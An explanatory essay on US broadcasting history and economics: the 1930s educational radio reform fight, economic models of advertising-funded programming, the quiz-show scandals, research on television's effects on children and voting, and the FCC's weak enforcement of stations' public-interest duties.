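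Two rival groups grew out of this disagreement. The National Advisory Council on Radio in Education, founded in the summer of 1930 with money from the Carnegie Corporation and John D. Rockefeller Jr., wanted educators to make programmes for commercial stations. The council employed Frost, and NBC had obtained the right to approve its director. University presidents held most of its senior posts, and with budgets shrinking, many of them saw free airtime as the cheapest way to broadcast. The National Committee on Education by Radio, founded that December with $200,000 from the Payne Fund, represented nine educational organisations and wanted independent stations. It had a bill drafted to reserve 15 per cent of channels for education and government, and persuaded Senator Simeon Fess of Ohio to introduce it. The committee also argued, in a submission to the radio commission, that the states already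 had reserved channels for their police and had an equal right to channels for teaching.

The two groups spent much of their energy fighting each other. The independents called the council a smokescreen for the industry, and the council's director, Levering Tyson, accused them of splitting the movement. Free airtime also had a drawback that the council did not publicize. A survey cited in the Senate in 1934 found that commercial stations had been unable to sell 80 per cent of the time they gave to educational or cultural programmes.

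### The Senate vote of May 1934

The reformers' best chance came when Congress was replacing the radio commission with the FCC. John Harney, the head of the Paulist Fathers, proposed an amendment, which Senators Robert Wagner, a New York Democrat, and Henry Hatfield, a West Virginia Republican, took up. It would have cancelled every broadcasting licence and given the new commission six months (90 days in the first version) to reassign all the frequencies. A quarter of the facilities would have gone to educational, religious, agricultural, labour, cooperative and similar non-profit associations. The text the NAB printed required these facilities to be as desirable as the commercial ones. Catholic groups around the country petitioned for the amendment.

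Wagner argued that commercial stations had captured 98 per cent of broadcasting without paying for it. Clarence Dill, who was in charge of the bill, replied mainly that non-profit groups could not afford stations. A high-powered station cost $100,000 to $200,000 to build and about as much again each year to run. The amendment therefore let non-profit groups sell enough airtime to support themselves. Dill estimated that they would have to sell 60 to 75 per cent of their valuable hours, so the country would just get more advertising stations with different owners. He also asked who would divide the reserved quarter among Catholics, Protestants, Jews and everyone else.

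The right to sell time made the plan affordable, but it lost the plan the support of Fess, who began the debate inclined to vote for the amendment because he was disgusted by commercial "pollution of the air". After hearing that the new stations could carry advertising, he said he could hardly support the amendment. Dill also pointed out that a conference of educators in Washington the week before had seen the amendment and asked only for "thorough, adequate, and impartial studies". Wagner replied that the radio commission had been studying the question since it was founded, while the commercial stations kept growing.

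The Senate rejected the amendment on 15 May 1934 by 42 votes to 23, with 31 senators not voting. Fess voted against it. According to Campbell's summary, McChesney emphasises the industry's lobbying. NBC gave the Chicago labour station sole use of its frequency, and the station's manager stopped campaigning for reform. CBS offered WLWL five more hours a day if the Paulists dropped the amendment, but they refused. However, the educators' own records support Dill's objections about cost, so the lobby did not simply invent them.

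Congress instead told the FCC to study whether the law should reserve fixed percentages for non-profit broadcasting. On 22 January 1935 the FCC recommended against doing so "at this time", and proposed a conference where educators and broadcasters could plan how to cooperate. The conference led to a committee of forty, which first met in February 1936. Its members generally agreed that nobody had yet found a solution and that more research should come first. The FCC did not reserve television channels for education until 1952.

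The vote came too late to explain most of the losses, but it helps explain why the colleges did not return. Educational institutions received only four new licences from 1934 to 1936. An earlier defeat may have mattered more. In 1927 the Senate's version of the Radio Act gave land-grant colleges, the state institutions that taught agriculture and engineering, preference in the allocation of frequencies. Negotiators from the two houses removed that clause because religious and other groups wanted the same treatment. If it had become law, the commission would have found it harder to assign those colleges shared and daytime channels in 1928.

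### McChesney, Hazlett and the financial record

In McChesney's account, commercial radio won a political fight that General Order 40 settled. The economist Thomas Hazlett also thinks politics shaped the system. Broadband Breakfast reports that he told the 2026 panel that lawmakers and broadcasters wanted the 1927 Act because the courts were about to treat frequencies as property under common law. The Act instead gave politicians discretion, which they used to protect established firms. McChesney's account suggests that the government should have set channels aside for the public, while Hazlett's suggests letting stations own their frequencies.

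The commission's record supports the point on which these accounts agree, that it favoured commercial stations. It protected established commercial stations, but not the many colleges that were also established broadcasters, some of them on the air since 1922.

Frost's figures allow a rough estimate of the commission's effect. If educational institutions had kept losing 9 per cent of their licences a year from 1928 to 1930, they would have lost about 23. They actually lost 45. The extra 22 are only about one in seven of all the losses up to 1936, but they account for more than half of the net fall in licences in those three years. This estimate may be too high, because the closure of many of the weakest stations by the end of 1925 could have made losses unusually low in 1926 and 1927, and the Depression, which began before the end of 1929, may have caused some of the later losses. It may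 also be too low, because bad broadcasting hours may have led some stations to close years later.

Owning their frequencies would not have solved the colleges' problem either, because many would probably have sold them. The Hearst newspaper chain offered the Paulists $500,000 for WLWL in 1931. They refused, but in 1937 they sold it to a watch company for $275,000. Reserved channels would have protected colleges from commercial rivals but would not have funded their programmes. A station could sometimes survive a poor allocation if its college was willing and able to keep paying. The stations of the University of Wisconsin and Ohio State University survived on daytime hours, despite repeated challenges to their licences.

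## What does advertising finance do to programmes?

In 1929 the Federal Radio Commission favoured stations that offered something for everyone within range, and accepted advertising as the way to pay for them. Whether such a station has a financial reason to serve everyone depends on what its advertisers are buying. Listeners pay nothing, so the station's customers are the advertisers, who pay for the number of people their message reaches. In the simplest economic models, a programme's revenue is its audience size times the number of advertisements times a fixed price per listener.

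Advertising revenue does not depend on how much each listener values the programme. Someone who would gladly have paid $5 to hear a lecture brings in the same few cents as someone who left the set on while cooking. Advertisers pay more to reach some people than others, but the difference depends on what those people are likely to buy. Any service that is free to users and paid for by advertisers, including some AI assistants, has this gap between how much users value it and how much the company earns.

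### Why competing channels copy each other

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner used this reasoning to explain why competing stations broadcast such similar programmes. For example, suppose 72 of 100 viewers want light entertainment, 18 want drama and 10 want education, and each watches only the kind they want. Channels open one at a time. Those showing the same kind of programme share its viewers equally, and each new channel picks the kind that will bring it the most viewers.

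| New channel | Viewers if it shows entertainment | Viewers if it shows drama | Viewers if it shows education | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 72 | 18 | 10 | Entertainment |
| 2nd | 36 | 18 | 10 | Entertainment |
| 3rd | 24 | 18 | 10 | Entertainment |
| 4th | 18 | 18 | 10 | Drama (a tie) |
| 5th | 18 | 9 | 10 | Entertainment |
| 6th | 14.4 | 9 | 10 | Entertainment |
| 7th | 12 | 9 | 10 | Entertainment |
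| 8th | 10.3 | 9 | 10 | Entertainment |
| 9th | 9 | 9 | 10 | Education |

The first three channels all show entertainment, because a third of the entertainment audience is larger than the whole audience for drama. The fourth shows drama, though entertainment would draw just as many viewers. If it showed entertainment instead, the fifth would show drama and the later channels would be the same. No channel shows education until the ninth, when another entertainment channel would draw fewer than ten viewers.

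With three competing channels, 28 of the 100 viewers have nothing they want to watch. If one company owned all three, it would show one programme of each kind and reach all 100, because a second entertainment channel would only take viewers from its first. In an FCC staff paper, *A Theory of Broadcast Media Concentration and Commercial Advertising*, Cunningham and Alexander (2002) say Steiner's main result is that a monopoly provides the best variety under certain restrictive conditions.

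For decades American viewers had only three national commercial networks, and it was doubtful that many more could exist. *Policy Discourse and Broadcast Practice* (Streeter, 1983) cites an estimate, reprinted by the FCC in 1980, that the spectrum and the economy could support six networks in ideal conditions and four in realistic ones. Cable and later technologies removed much of this limit. Wildman and Owen point out in *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry* that the older analysis of variety dealt with a shortage of channels that new technology was easing.

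Steiner's case for monopoly also depends on viewers refusing their second choice. If the drama and education viewers would watch entertainment rather than switch off, a monopolist could reach all 100 people with entertainment alone and would have no reason to make anything else. Streeter calls settling for a second choice "least objectionable program" viewing, and argues that because of it, competition between networks does not always give viewers what they want either, because a large audience may include many people who would have preferred something else.

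### How much viewers care, and how much advertisements annoy them

Steiner counted a programme's viewers, and Spence and Owen (1977), in *Television Programming, Monopolistic Competition, and Welfare*, also considered how much the programme is worth to them. Suppose a programme costs $20 to make and advertisers pay $1 per viewer. The third entertainment channel in the example earns $24, so it goes ahead even if its viewers would be almost as happy with the other two. The education programme would earn $10, so nobody makes it, even if its ten viewers would have paid $4 each, or $40 in total.

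A pay channel could charge those ten people $3 each and cover its costs. Cunningham and Alexander report that in Spence and Owen's analysis, pay television reduces but does not remove the bias against such programmes. If one viewer would pay $15 and the other nine $1.50 each, the programme is worth $28.50 to them in total, but no single price would raise more than $15. Spence and Owen also found that an advertising-funded monopoly makes the bias worse, whereas Steiner's example suggests the opposite.

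These models took the number of advertisements as fixed. In *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, Anderson and Coate (2005) let stations choose the number and assumed that viewers dislike advertisements. A viewer's benefit from a programme in their model is β − γa − τλ, where β is the value of a programme that suits the viewer perfectly, a is the number of advertisements and γ is the nuisance of each one. In the last term, λ is how far the programme is from the viewer's taste, on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ is how much that distance reduces the benefit.

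A station funded by advertising can run too many advertisements or too few. Suppose one more advertisement is worth 3 cents per viewer to the advertiser but annoys each viewer as much as losing 5 cents would. The advertisement does more harm than good, but if the programme is good enough that nobody leaves, the station loses nothing by running it. If the advertisement instead annoys each viewer only as much as losing 1 cent would, it does more good than harm. The station may still turn it away, because only that station can sell access to its viewers, and it can charge every advertiser more by keeping space scarce.

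The best level of advertising for society is the one at which the last advertiser would pay exactly γ per viewer. Two competing stations instead add advertisements until R′(a) = (γ/τ)R(a), where a is the number of advertisements and R(a) is the revenue from each viewer. The left side is the extra revenue per viewer from one more advertisement, and the right side is the revenue lost because some viewers change channel. The two rules give the same amount of advertising only by coincidence.

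Hoover had expected annoyed listeners to discipline stations. In this model, they do so only if another station is a close substitute, meaning that τ is small. The discipline also weakens when one company owns both stations. Anderson and Coate quote radio analysts who observed, after ownership became more concentrated in the late 1990s, that new owners were adding commercials because they also owned the station listeners were most likely to switch to. Cunningham and Alexander's model, which does not assume that people dislike advertisements, also predicts that in most cases having fewer owners will increase advertising's share of airtime.

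The market can also supply too few programmes or too many. Suppose 1,000 viewers have one channel, and a second channel of a different kind would attract half of them and be worth $50 to viewers in total. Suppose also that the advertisements hardly bother them. If advertisers pay 4 cents a viewer, the second channel would earn $20, so nobody would open it at a cost of $30, even though viewers would gain $50. If advertisers pay 12 cents, it would earn $60 and would open even at a cost of $55, which is more than viewers would gain. This can happen because the new channel earns its revenue by taking viewers whom advertisers could already reach on the first.

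Anderson and Coate suggest that undersupply may explain why public broadcasting is common in the early stages of a country's development, when there is less to advertise. Undersupply cannot explain why the United States and Britain, both rich countries in 1922, chose different broadcasting systems.

Anderson and Coate's model also casts doubt on Steiner's example of channels all showing the same kind of programme. If two channels show interchangeable entertainment, each will cut its advertisements to attract the other's viewers until neither earns anything, so the second would do better to show drama. But Anderson and Coate acknowledge that two comedies are not fully interchangeable, so channels can profitably offer the same kind of programme, and viewers gain something from the choice. Steiner's example therefore probably exaggerates both how much channels would copy each other and how wasteful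 that would be. The neglect of small audiences with strong preferences is a more robust result, because it follows from advertisers paying per viewer.

The analysis so far treats what advertisers are willing to pay as a benefit to society, because it assumes that advertising tells people about goods they want. If advertising mainly persuades people to want things they do not need, the ideal amount is zero. Anderson and Coate conclude that tax-funded broadcasting would then be better, if one ignores the politics of running it.

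### When sponsors made the programmes

In American network radio from the early 1930s, the sponsor often chose the programmes, whereas in these models the broadcaster does. A company bought a regular half-hour or hour, and its advertising agency hired the writers and performers. Procter & Gamble and other soap makers paid for daily serials aimed at women at home, which became known as soap operas. Early television used the same arrangement for programmes such as *Kraft Television Theatre* and *Texaco Star Theater*.

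A sponsor whose name was in a programme's title cared about the content as well as the size of the audience, because the public might associate the company with anything in the programme. The tobacco company behind NBC's *Camel News Caravan* did not want the news to show people smoking cigars, though it made an exception for Winston Churchill. In 1956 Rod Serling wrote a play for *The United States Steel Hour* that drew on the murder of Emmett Till, a black teenager lynched in Mississippi. After segregationists threatened a boycott, the programme's makers moved the story to New England and removed anything that suggested the South. In 1959 CBS broadcast a play about the Nuremberg trials with the gas industry as a sponsor, and silenced references to gas in the death camps.

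These famous cases do not show how often sponsors interfered. Some companies chose to pay for serious programmes because they wanted prestige and did not need a mass audience. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which sold mostly to other businesses, sponsored Edward R. Murrow's current affairs programme *See It Now* on CBS from 1951. It was still the sponsor in 1954, when Murrow attacked Senator Joseph McCarthy, then at the height of his campaign against alleged communists. Sponsorship could therefore support a programme that payment per viewer would not. But the programme depended on one company's goodwill, and Alcoa withdrew in 1955.

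### The quiz-show scandals

In June 1955 CBS launched *The $64,000 Question* in the half-hour before *See It Now*. The new programme, sponsored by the cosmetics company Revlon, soon became the most popular on American television, and Revlon's sales rose sharply. The large audience also made *See It Now*'s half-hour much more valuable, and CBS cut *See It Now* from a weekly programme to occasional specials.

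Revlon's executives met the producers regularly and told them which contestants they wanted to win or lose. The producers could often arrange this by choosing questions they knew a contestant could or could not answer. The makers of Geritol, a tonic, sponsored NBC's *Twenty-One*, which began in 1956. In an early episode that was not rigged, the contestants missed question after question. The sponsor complained, and its producers began to script the contests. They gave Herbert Stempel answers for weeks, then told him to lose to Charles Van Doren, a young teacher at Columbia University whom they expected audiences to like more. Van Doren won $129,000 and became a national celebrity.

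The fraud began to come out in August 1958, after a contestant on another quiz, *Dotto*, found a rival's notebook with the answers in it. Many witnesses lied to a New York grand jury. In November 1959 Van Doren admitted to a committee of the House of Representatives that he had received questions and answers in advance. Rigging a quiz was not a crime until Congress made it one in 1960. According to Holt's *A History of Broadcast Regulations* (2018), the quiz scandal and the exposure of "payola" (record companies' secret payments to disc jockeys) led the FCC to restate what it expected of stations.

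Advertising was only one cause of the quiz-show rigging. The producers had their own reasons to want a hit, and a publicly funded broadcaster could fake a contest too. But a dull, honest quiz cost the sponsor sales every week, and the sponsor had direct access to the people who chose the questions. After the scandals, the networks took much more control over programmes and sold short advertising spots to several companies. They had already begun to do this, partly because television was becoming too expensive for a single sponsor. An advertiser with one minute in an hour had much less influence over the script, but the networks' income still depended on the size of the audience.

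### What happened where commercial television arrived

The effects of commercial programmes on viewers are difficult to measure because heavy viewers differ from light viewers in many other ways. Several economists have dealt with this by comparing places that received television, or more of it, at different times for reasons unrelated to the people living there.

Commercial channels reached some Norwegian municipalities earlier than others as cable networks spread in the 1980s. Using these differences, Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019), in *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, found that boys with more exposure grew up to have lower cognitive ability and were less likely to finish high school. They found no effect on girls' graduation. The losses appeared to be largest for boys from more educated families. They argue that light entertainment displaced more stimulating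 activities, and boys in those families may have had more to lose.

Italian law barred private stations from broadcasting nationally in the early 1980s, so Silvio Berlusconi bought local stations and had them show the same programmes at the same time. By 1985 his network, later called Mediaset, reached about half the population. Its channels carried soap operas, cartoons, quizzes and sport, with no news until 1991, while the public broadcaster RAI concentrated on news, education and political discussion. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) asked in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* whether places that received these channels early went on to vote differently.

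Durante and colleagues calculated the strength of Mediaset's signal in each municipality in 1985, and what it would have been without mountains in the way. They could then compare nearby towns that would have had similar reception on flat ground. In the 2017 version of the study, they estimated that a signal stronger by one standard deviation, a measure of spread, added 0.85 percentage points to the vote for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, in 1994. The effect persisted through five elections. Towns with better reception were still slightly richer and better educated after the adjustment for terrain, so the economists also controlled for income and education. Voting before 1994 showed no comparable pattern.

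The effect came almost entirely from two age groups. A signal stronger by one standard deviation raised the likelihood of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 percentage points among people who were under ten in 1985, and by 9.8 points among those 55 or older. The older group had become attached to the channels and later watched their pro-Berlusconi news. People exposed as children scored lower on tests as adults, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in numeracy and a fifth in literacy, though the literacy result is statistically weaker. These gaps are equivalent to 3 to 4 points on an IQ scale. People exposed as children were also less interested in politics and less likely to belong to voluntary associations. These effects are large for a few extra years of television, so their exact size warrants some caution.

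American evidence points the other way. Television reached some cities in the 1940s and others several years later, so children of the same age had different amounts of it before starting school. In *Does Television Rot Your Brain?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro used test scores from a 1965 national survey of pupils and estimated that an extra year of preschool television raised scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. They could rule out losses greater than about 0.03 standard deviations per year. The gains in reading and general knowledge were largest for children whose families mainly spoke another language, whose mothers had not finished high school, or who were not white. They found no sign of harm to later schooling or earnings.

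*More Channels, Lower Scores* (Caria, Checchi and colleagues, 2026), a study of Italy's switch to digital television, helps to reconcile these findings. Between 2008 and 2012, the switch increased the number of national channels from seven to more than a hundred, and children's entertainment from about 12 hours a day across all channels to 179. The study found that two years after the switch, pupils' scores had fallen by 0.08 standard deviations in literacy and 0.12 in mathematics. The fall was concentrated in primary schools and was larger where lessons ended at midday, leaving children's afternoons free. The loss in literacy was smaller for pupils from migrant families. The paper also cites a study of Britain's digital switchover in which 11-year-olds' scores rose, apparently because television kept some disadvantaged children away from riskier pastimes.

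Television thus seems to do harm when it replaces reading or study, and may help when it exposes children to more language than they would otherwise hear. This explanation fits the results better than whether the television was commercial. Advertising paid for the American programmes of the 1950s, which did no measurable damage, while the two children's entertainment channels whose audiences Caria and colleagues tracked, Rai YoYo and Rai Gulp, belonged to Italy's public broadcaster. None of these studies compares similar programmes funded in different ways, so none isolates the effect of advertising. They are evidence about entertainment, which advertising encourages broadcasters to supply but which public broadcasters also make.

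### The case for advertising

The strongest economic argument for advertising is that it makes programmes free to watch. Once a programme is on the air, another viewer costs the station nothing, so a price that stops someone from watching denies them a benefit without saving any money. Anderson and Coate found that if charging viewers does not lead to more programmes, it leaves viewers and advertisers worse off and only broadcasters better off. A compulsory licence fee avoids charging for each programme, but poor households have to pay it too. Advertising also takes up viewers' time and annoys them. In November 1999, the American networks gave between 12 and 21 minutes of each prime-time hour to commercials, promotions and announcements.

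Advertising also gives broadcasters a reason to find out what people like. Mark Fowler, who became chairman of the FCC in 1981, and Daniel Brenner argued that broadcasters should respond to their audiences instead of acting as trustees. In a passage quoted by Holt, they wrote, "The public's interest, then, defines the public interest." Evidence from Italy gives some support to their suspicion of programmes chosen for the public's own good. Digital television gave Italian children an educational channel, Rai Scuola, along with cartoons. Viewing of the two main entertainment channels rose from about 5 minutes a day to nearly 30, while viewing of Rai Scuola stayed close to zero. Rai Scuola could teach little with so few viewers, though a better channel might have done more, as the American public television programme *Sesame Street* did. Fowler and Brenner's argument has a weakness, however,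 because audience counts measure only what people chose from the programmes on offer, not how much they wanted it or what else they would have watched.

The third argument for advertising is that it makes broadcasters independent of the state. A station funded by advertising does not need a minister or a parliament to renew its budget, which is partly why Hoover preferred private broadcasting. Italy's experience suggests that this protection is limited. In 1984 prosecutors tried to have Mediaset's transmitters disconnected because the network was breaking the law, but Bettino Craxi's government issued a decree that saved it. Craxi was a political ally of Mediaset's owner, Silvio Berlusconi, who became prime minister ten years later. Mediaset did not need public funding, but it still needed the government's permission to broadcast, and its news favoured Berlusconi.

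## Did the general duty to serve the public bind commercial stations?

In principle, the public interest standard makes up for advertisers' neglect of small audiences, because a station that fails its community can lose its frequency to someone else. But the FCC almost never took a frequency away for that reason. *The Policy and Regulatory Landscape*, part of the FCC staff's 2011 review of the news media, reported that the agency had granted well over 100,000 license renewals in more than 75 years and had refused four because a station failed to meet its public interest programming obligation.

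That is fewer than one refusal in 25,000. The count leaves out refusals on other grounds, and it starts too late to include the stations that the Federal Radio Commission closed in 1928. A low number of refusals also does not prove that a rule is weak, since a regulator need not punish stations that obey. A better test is what happened to stations that plainly disobeyed.

### Promises and performance

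Enforcement was meant to work in four steps. An applicant told the commission what it would broadcast. Once on the air, the station kept a log of its programmes. When the licence came up for renewal, every three years by the 1940s, the commission compared the station's record with its promises and considered any objections. If the commission could not find that renewal would serve the public interest, it held a hearing and could then refuse to renew the licence.

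KIEV, a station in Glendale, California, got its licence in 1932 by promising to spend a third of its time on educational and semi-educational programmes and a fifth on unsponsored farm programmes. The radio commission thought Glendale needed such a station, and halved the hours of one in Las Vegas to make room for it. In December 1938, government inspectors recorded three days of KIEV's broadcasts. Records and commercials filled all but 23 minutes of the 36 hours. On one of those days, the station broadcast 264 commercial announcements, about one every three minutes.

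The FCC concluded in 1940 that it might well be justified in refusing to renew KIEV's licence. It renewed the licence anyway, because the station had since hired someone to arrange civic programmes and had cut back on records and advertising. The improvement did not last. In one week of April 1944 the station broadcast 1,034 commercial announcements and eight public service ones, and recorded music filled more than 88 per cent of its programme time.

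The FCC published this history in *Public Service Responsibility of Broadcast Licensees* (1946), known as the Blue Book. A year earlier the FCC's chairman, Paul Porter, had admitted that the commission automatically renewed licences despite a "vast disparity between promises and performance", partly because it was short of staff. KIEV's case suggests that more staff would not have been enough, because the commission did inspect the station, found that it had broken its promises, and then accepted new ones. A station treated this way had little to lose by ignoring its promises until somebody noticed.

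### The Blue Book and the "vast wasteland"

The Blue Book listed four things the FCC would look for when renewing a station's licence: "sustaining" (unsponsored) programmes, live local programmes, discussion of public issues, and restraint in advertising. The FCC valued sustaining programmes because they could serve minority tastes and non-profit groups, and cover subjects no sponsor would want. Each station would forecast its mix of programmes, and the FCC would compare the forecast with what the station aired on seven sample days spread over the year.

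An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute describes this as an attempt to make licences depend on giving a percentage of airtime to non-profit public affairs programmes. The text is milder. The FCC asked for "a reasonable proportion" of sustaining programmes without defining "reasonable", and promised to treat each station's forecast as an estimate, not a binding pledge.

Even so, the industry had reason to be alarmed. By early 1946 the commission was holding up the renewals of more than 300 stations, nearly a third of those on the air, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Blue Book*. Broadcasters accused the government of trying to control radio. They also complained that the FCC had judged the whole industry by a few bad stations, and the FCC's profit figures did come from the unusually good war years. Pickard (2011), a historian of the episode, argues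 that red-baiting, or portraying reformers as communists, defeated the policy.

One station that the FCC had criticized in the Blue Book, Hearst's very profitable WBAL in Baltimore, faced a serious rival when the newspaper columnists Drew Pearson and Robert Allen applied to take over its frequency in September 1946. Variety (1946) called the application the biggest bombshell in radio since the Blue Book. Hearst kept the station, and no station lost its licence for the failings the FCC had described. Ten years later radio carried even fewer sustaining programmes, though by then television had taken over much of what the networks used to provide.

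After the quiz-show scandals, the FCC tried again. In 1960 it listed fourteen elements it thought a station usually needed, including religious programmes, weather reports and sport. (In the 2011 review, its staff wrongly attributed this list to the Blue Book.) The FCC added that the list was neither complete nor fixed, so a station that offered nine of the fourteen still could not tell whether it had done enough.

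The following year Newton Minow, President Kennedy's new FCC chairman, addressed the National Association of Broadcasters. His speech, *Television and the Public Interest* (Minow, 1961), soon became known as the *Vast Wasteland Speech* because he called television a "vast wasteland". He said that the FCC had often renewed licences as a formality and that this would stop. He added, "There is nothing permanent or sacred about a broadcast license". But none of the four refusals to renew a licence that FCC staff later counted dates from his time as chairman.

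Minow's critics ask whose judgement he meant to enforce. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's free-market critique, *Camelot and misuse of the public interest*, accuses him of equating the public interest with his own taste in programmes. Lee Loevinger, an FCC commissioner, made a similar objection in a speech reported in Christianity Today's *Religious Programming* (1965), saying that the commission had no business deciding whether a station broadcast too much or too little religion.

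The duty was hard to enforce because the First Amendment also protects broadcasters' speech, and an official who refuses a licence for poor programmes has to say what good ones are. The courts allowed the FCC to use the public-interest standard but did not define it. Brookings recounts that a federal appeals court held in 1956 that the public interest did not lend itself to precise definition, and asked only that the FCC not apply it arbitrarily. The commission usually dealt with the problem by letting stations choose their own programmes.

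### How viewers in Mississippi won a hearing

The hardest test of the system was WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. Although more than 40 per cent of its audience was black, WLBT had no black employees. According to a 1955 complaint, it had cut off a network programme featuring a lawyer for the NAACP, the civil rights organization, and put up a sign that read "Sorry, Cable Trouble". The FCC renewed the station's licence in the late 1950s after deciding that its breaches of the Fairness Doctrine were isolated. In 1962 the station's manager broadcast editorials against the admission of James Meredith, a black student, to the University of Mississippi.

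In 1964 Everett Parker, who ran the communications office of the United Church of Christ, trained a group of white residents to monitor the station's programmes. He and two black leaders in Mississippi, Aaron Henry and R. L. T. Smith, asked the FCC not to renew the station's licence. The commission replied that they had no right to take part, because only people who stood to lose money or suffer electrical interference could formally object. In practice, that meant other businesses. The commission then voted 4 to 2 to renew the licence for one year, on condition that the station stop discriminating.

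*Changing Channels* (Mills, 2004), a history based on the FCC's files, found that Henry Geller, the commission's general counsel, wrote this decision but disagreed with it. He had argued for a hearing and lost. He then wrote that Mississippi urgently needed a fair station and that WLBT might become one, reasoning he later called "really totally wrong".

In March 1966 a federal appeals court overruled the FCC in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (Burger 1966) and gave responsible representatives of the audience the right to contest a renewal. Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, noted that the FCC admitted it could not monitor thousands of stations. Rival broadcasters might also keep quiet in the hope that others would do the same for them, he reasoned, so if listeners could not object, perhaps nobody would. He compared the FCC's one-year renewal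 to posting a wolf to guard the sheep, and held that a station seeking renewal must "run on his record".

The FCC held its hearing in Jackson in May 1967. The examiner required the challengers to prove their case, although the station was applying for the licence, and he dismissed their week of monitoring as "worthless". The commission renewed the licence again in 1968, by 5 votes to 2. In June 1969 the court cancelled that renewal, called the commission's conduct "beyond repair" and told it to invite new applications (Burger, 1969, *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC*). The 2011 review by FCC staff dates the case to 1965, but that was the year of the one-year renewal.

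The FCC therefore never decided on its own that WLBT should lose its licence. The court did not declare the owner unfit, and left it free to apply again. A non-profit group, Communications Improvement, ran the station from 1971, according to Mississippi State University's *Newscast Scripts*. It appointed William Dilday, whom Mills describes as the country's first black station manager, and he sent reporters to cover stories the station had always ignored. Five groups competed for the permanent licence. In December 1979, more than fifteen years after the original petition, the FCC awarded it to a merged group with majority black ownership.

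Citizens' groups in other cities used their new right to bargain with stations over hiring and programmes. But Burger had predicted that the cost of these cases would limit how many people brought them, because lawyers could not expect a share of any damages. The group that first included Aaron Henry stayed in the contest for WLBT partly because a Texas banker was willing to pay its costs.

### Interviews and percentages

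During the 1970s the FCC made the duty more concrete. Under its ascertainment rules, detailed in 1971, station owners and senior managers had to interview community leaders to learn which local problems mattered, rather than which programmes would be popular. The station then chose its own programmes in response, so the FCC could check that the interviews had taken place without judging what went on the air.

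From 1973, FCC staff could renew a commercial television station's licence by themselves if at least 10 per cent of its programming was something other than entertainment. If it was less, the commissioners had to examine the case. The threshold was 8 per cent for AM radio stations and 6 per cent for FM. In 1976 the FCC added that a television station should have at least 5 per cent local programming and 5 per cent news or public affairs. For a station on the air from six in the morning until midnight, 10 per cent was one hour and 48 minutes a day, and 5 per cent was 54 minutes.

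A station that missed one of these thresholds faced closer scrutiny but did not automatically lose its licence. The thresholds did not measure quality, but a manager could now work out roughly how much programming was enough, which had been impossible under the Blue Book or the 1960 list.

Three of the four refusals had little to do with the amount of public service a station provided. WLBT had mistreated its black viewers. A radio station in Media, Pennsylvania, lost its licence in 1970 after a host made false statements about race relations and other public issues, and the station failed to carry an interfaith programme it had promised. An appeals court upheld that decision in *Brandywine-Main Line Radio Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*. A group of stations in Alabama had excluded black people from programming decisions, but these were public television stations that did not depend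 on advertisers.

Only the last case, in 1980, was about a commercial station that simply did too little. The FCC refused to renew the licence of a San Diego radio station because it broadcast almost no news, public affairs or other public service programmes. The percentages then in force probably made such a decision easier to defend. The FCC dropped them for radio the next year.

### Leaving it to the market

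Charles Ferris, an FCC chairman appointed by President Carter, led the deregulation of radio in 1981, though people often associate it with the Reagan administration. The FCC abolished the programme percentages, the formal ascertainment interviews, the limits on advertising and the requirement to keep detailed programme logs. It still expected every station to respond to local issues, but let each decide how. It also reasoned that a station need not provide news if others in the area did.

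FCC staff were already losing faith in rules about programmes. The FCC's *Broadcast Bureau Planning White Paper*, from about 1980, assumed that the bureau's resources would hardly grow and concluded that "structural" regulation would generally serve the public better than rules about conduct. Structural regulation covers matters such as who may own stations and how many can compete.

Mark Fowler, Reagan's FCC chairman, went further. He called television "a toaster with pictures" and saw no reason to regulate it differently from other appliances. Like Hoover, he expected audiences to discipline stations by leaving, and he thought flexibility would encourage stations to experiment. His argument was more persuasive than Hoover's because cable and satellites were now competing with broadcasters, as Mueller pointed out at the time in *Spectrum Fees vs. Spectrum Liberation*. In 1984 the FCC removed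 the rules for television that it had already removed for radio.

Audience pressure could not protect the small audiences that advertisers neglect. The FCC's claim that other stations would fill the gaps was also weak, because if covering the city council loses money, every station has a reason to leave that coverage to the others.

The commission also kept citizens' challenges as its main means of enforcement while taking away the programme logs that challengers depended on for evidence. In 1983 a federal appeals court upheld most of the radio decision but found it "almost beyond belief" that the FCC would deprive challengers of the logs. After further argument in court, the FCC settled on requiring each station to list, every three months, the programmes that had best dealt with local issues and to keep the list in a public file.

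Congress removed most of the remaining pressure on stations in 1996. It lengthened licences to eight years and ended the contests in which a rival could apply for a commercial station's frequency at renewal. Those contests had worked badly, because the FCC had to compare an existing station's record with a newcomer's promises, and some rivals were suspected of applying only to be paid to withdraw. Under the new law, the FCC could consider a rival only after deciding to refuse to renew the existing station's licence.

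The 2011 staff analysis found 520 local television stations that broadcast no local news, 258 of them commercial. A third of commercial stations broadcast either no local news or less than half an hour a day. There is no matching count from before 1984, so these figures do not show how much deregulation was to blame. Many of the commercial stations were not affiliated with a network and may never have been able to afford a newsroom. A separate FCC count found that 82 per cent of non-commercial educational stations also had no local news, so advertising alone does not explain its absence.

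### What the FCC still checked

Under the system that remained, the FCC rarely saw the quarterly lists. A station applying for renewal ticked a box to certify that the lists were in its file. Anyone else who wanted to read them had to visit the station's main studio. If lists were missing, the station paid a small fine and the FCC renewed its licence.

When FCC staff looked at some of the lists, they found that one Midwestern station's list included an audition for *America's Next Top Model* at a sushi restaurant, under "Community Involvement", and a competition to win an ice cream cake. An employee of a New England station who was asked for its list handed over the programme schedule, which included *Frasier* and *Family Feud*. KNBC in Los Angeles filed 112 pages for a single quarter, with the date, time and subject of each item of news and public affairs. The FCC had never explained what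 it wanted, and it treated both kinds of list as adequate.

The industry carried out many of the inspections itself. Under a scheme that began in the 1990s, a state broadcasters' association could arrange to inspect a station and certify it for three years, during which the FCC would not normally make random visits. By the end of 2010, about 48 per cent of television stations and 26 per cent of radio stations were taking part. An inspector who found violations did not have to tell the FCC, and could work with the station until it passed. The FCC had never fully reviewed the scheme. Better inspections would still not have revealed much about programmes, because inspectors checked transmitters, towers and whether the lists were complete.

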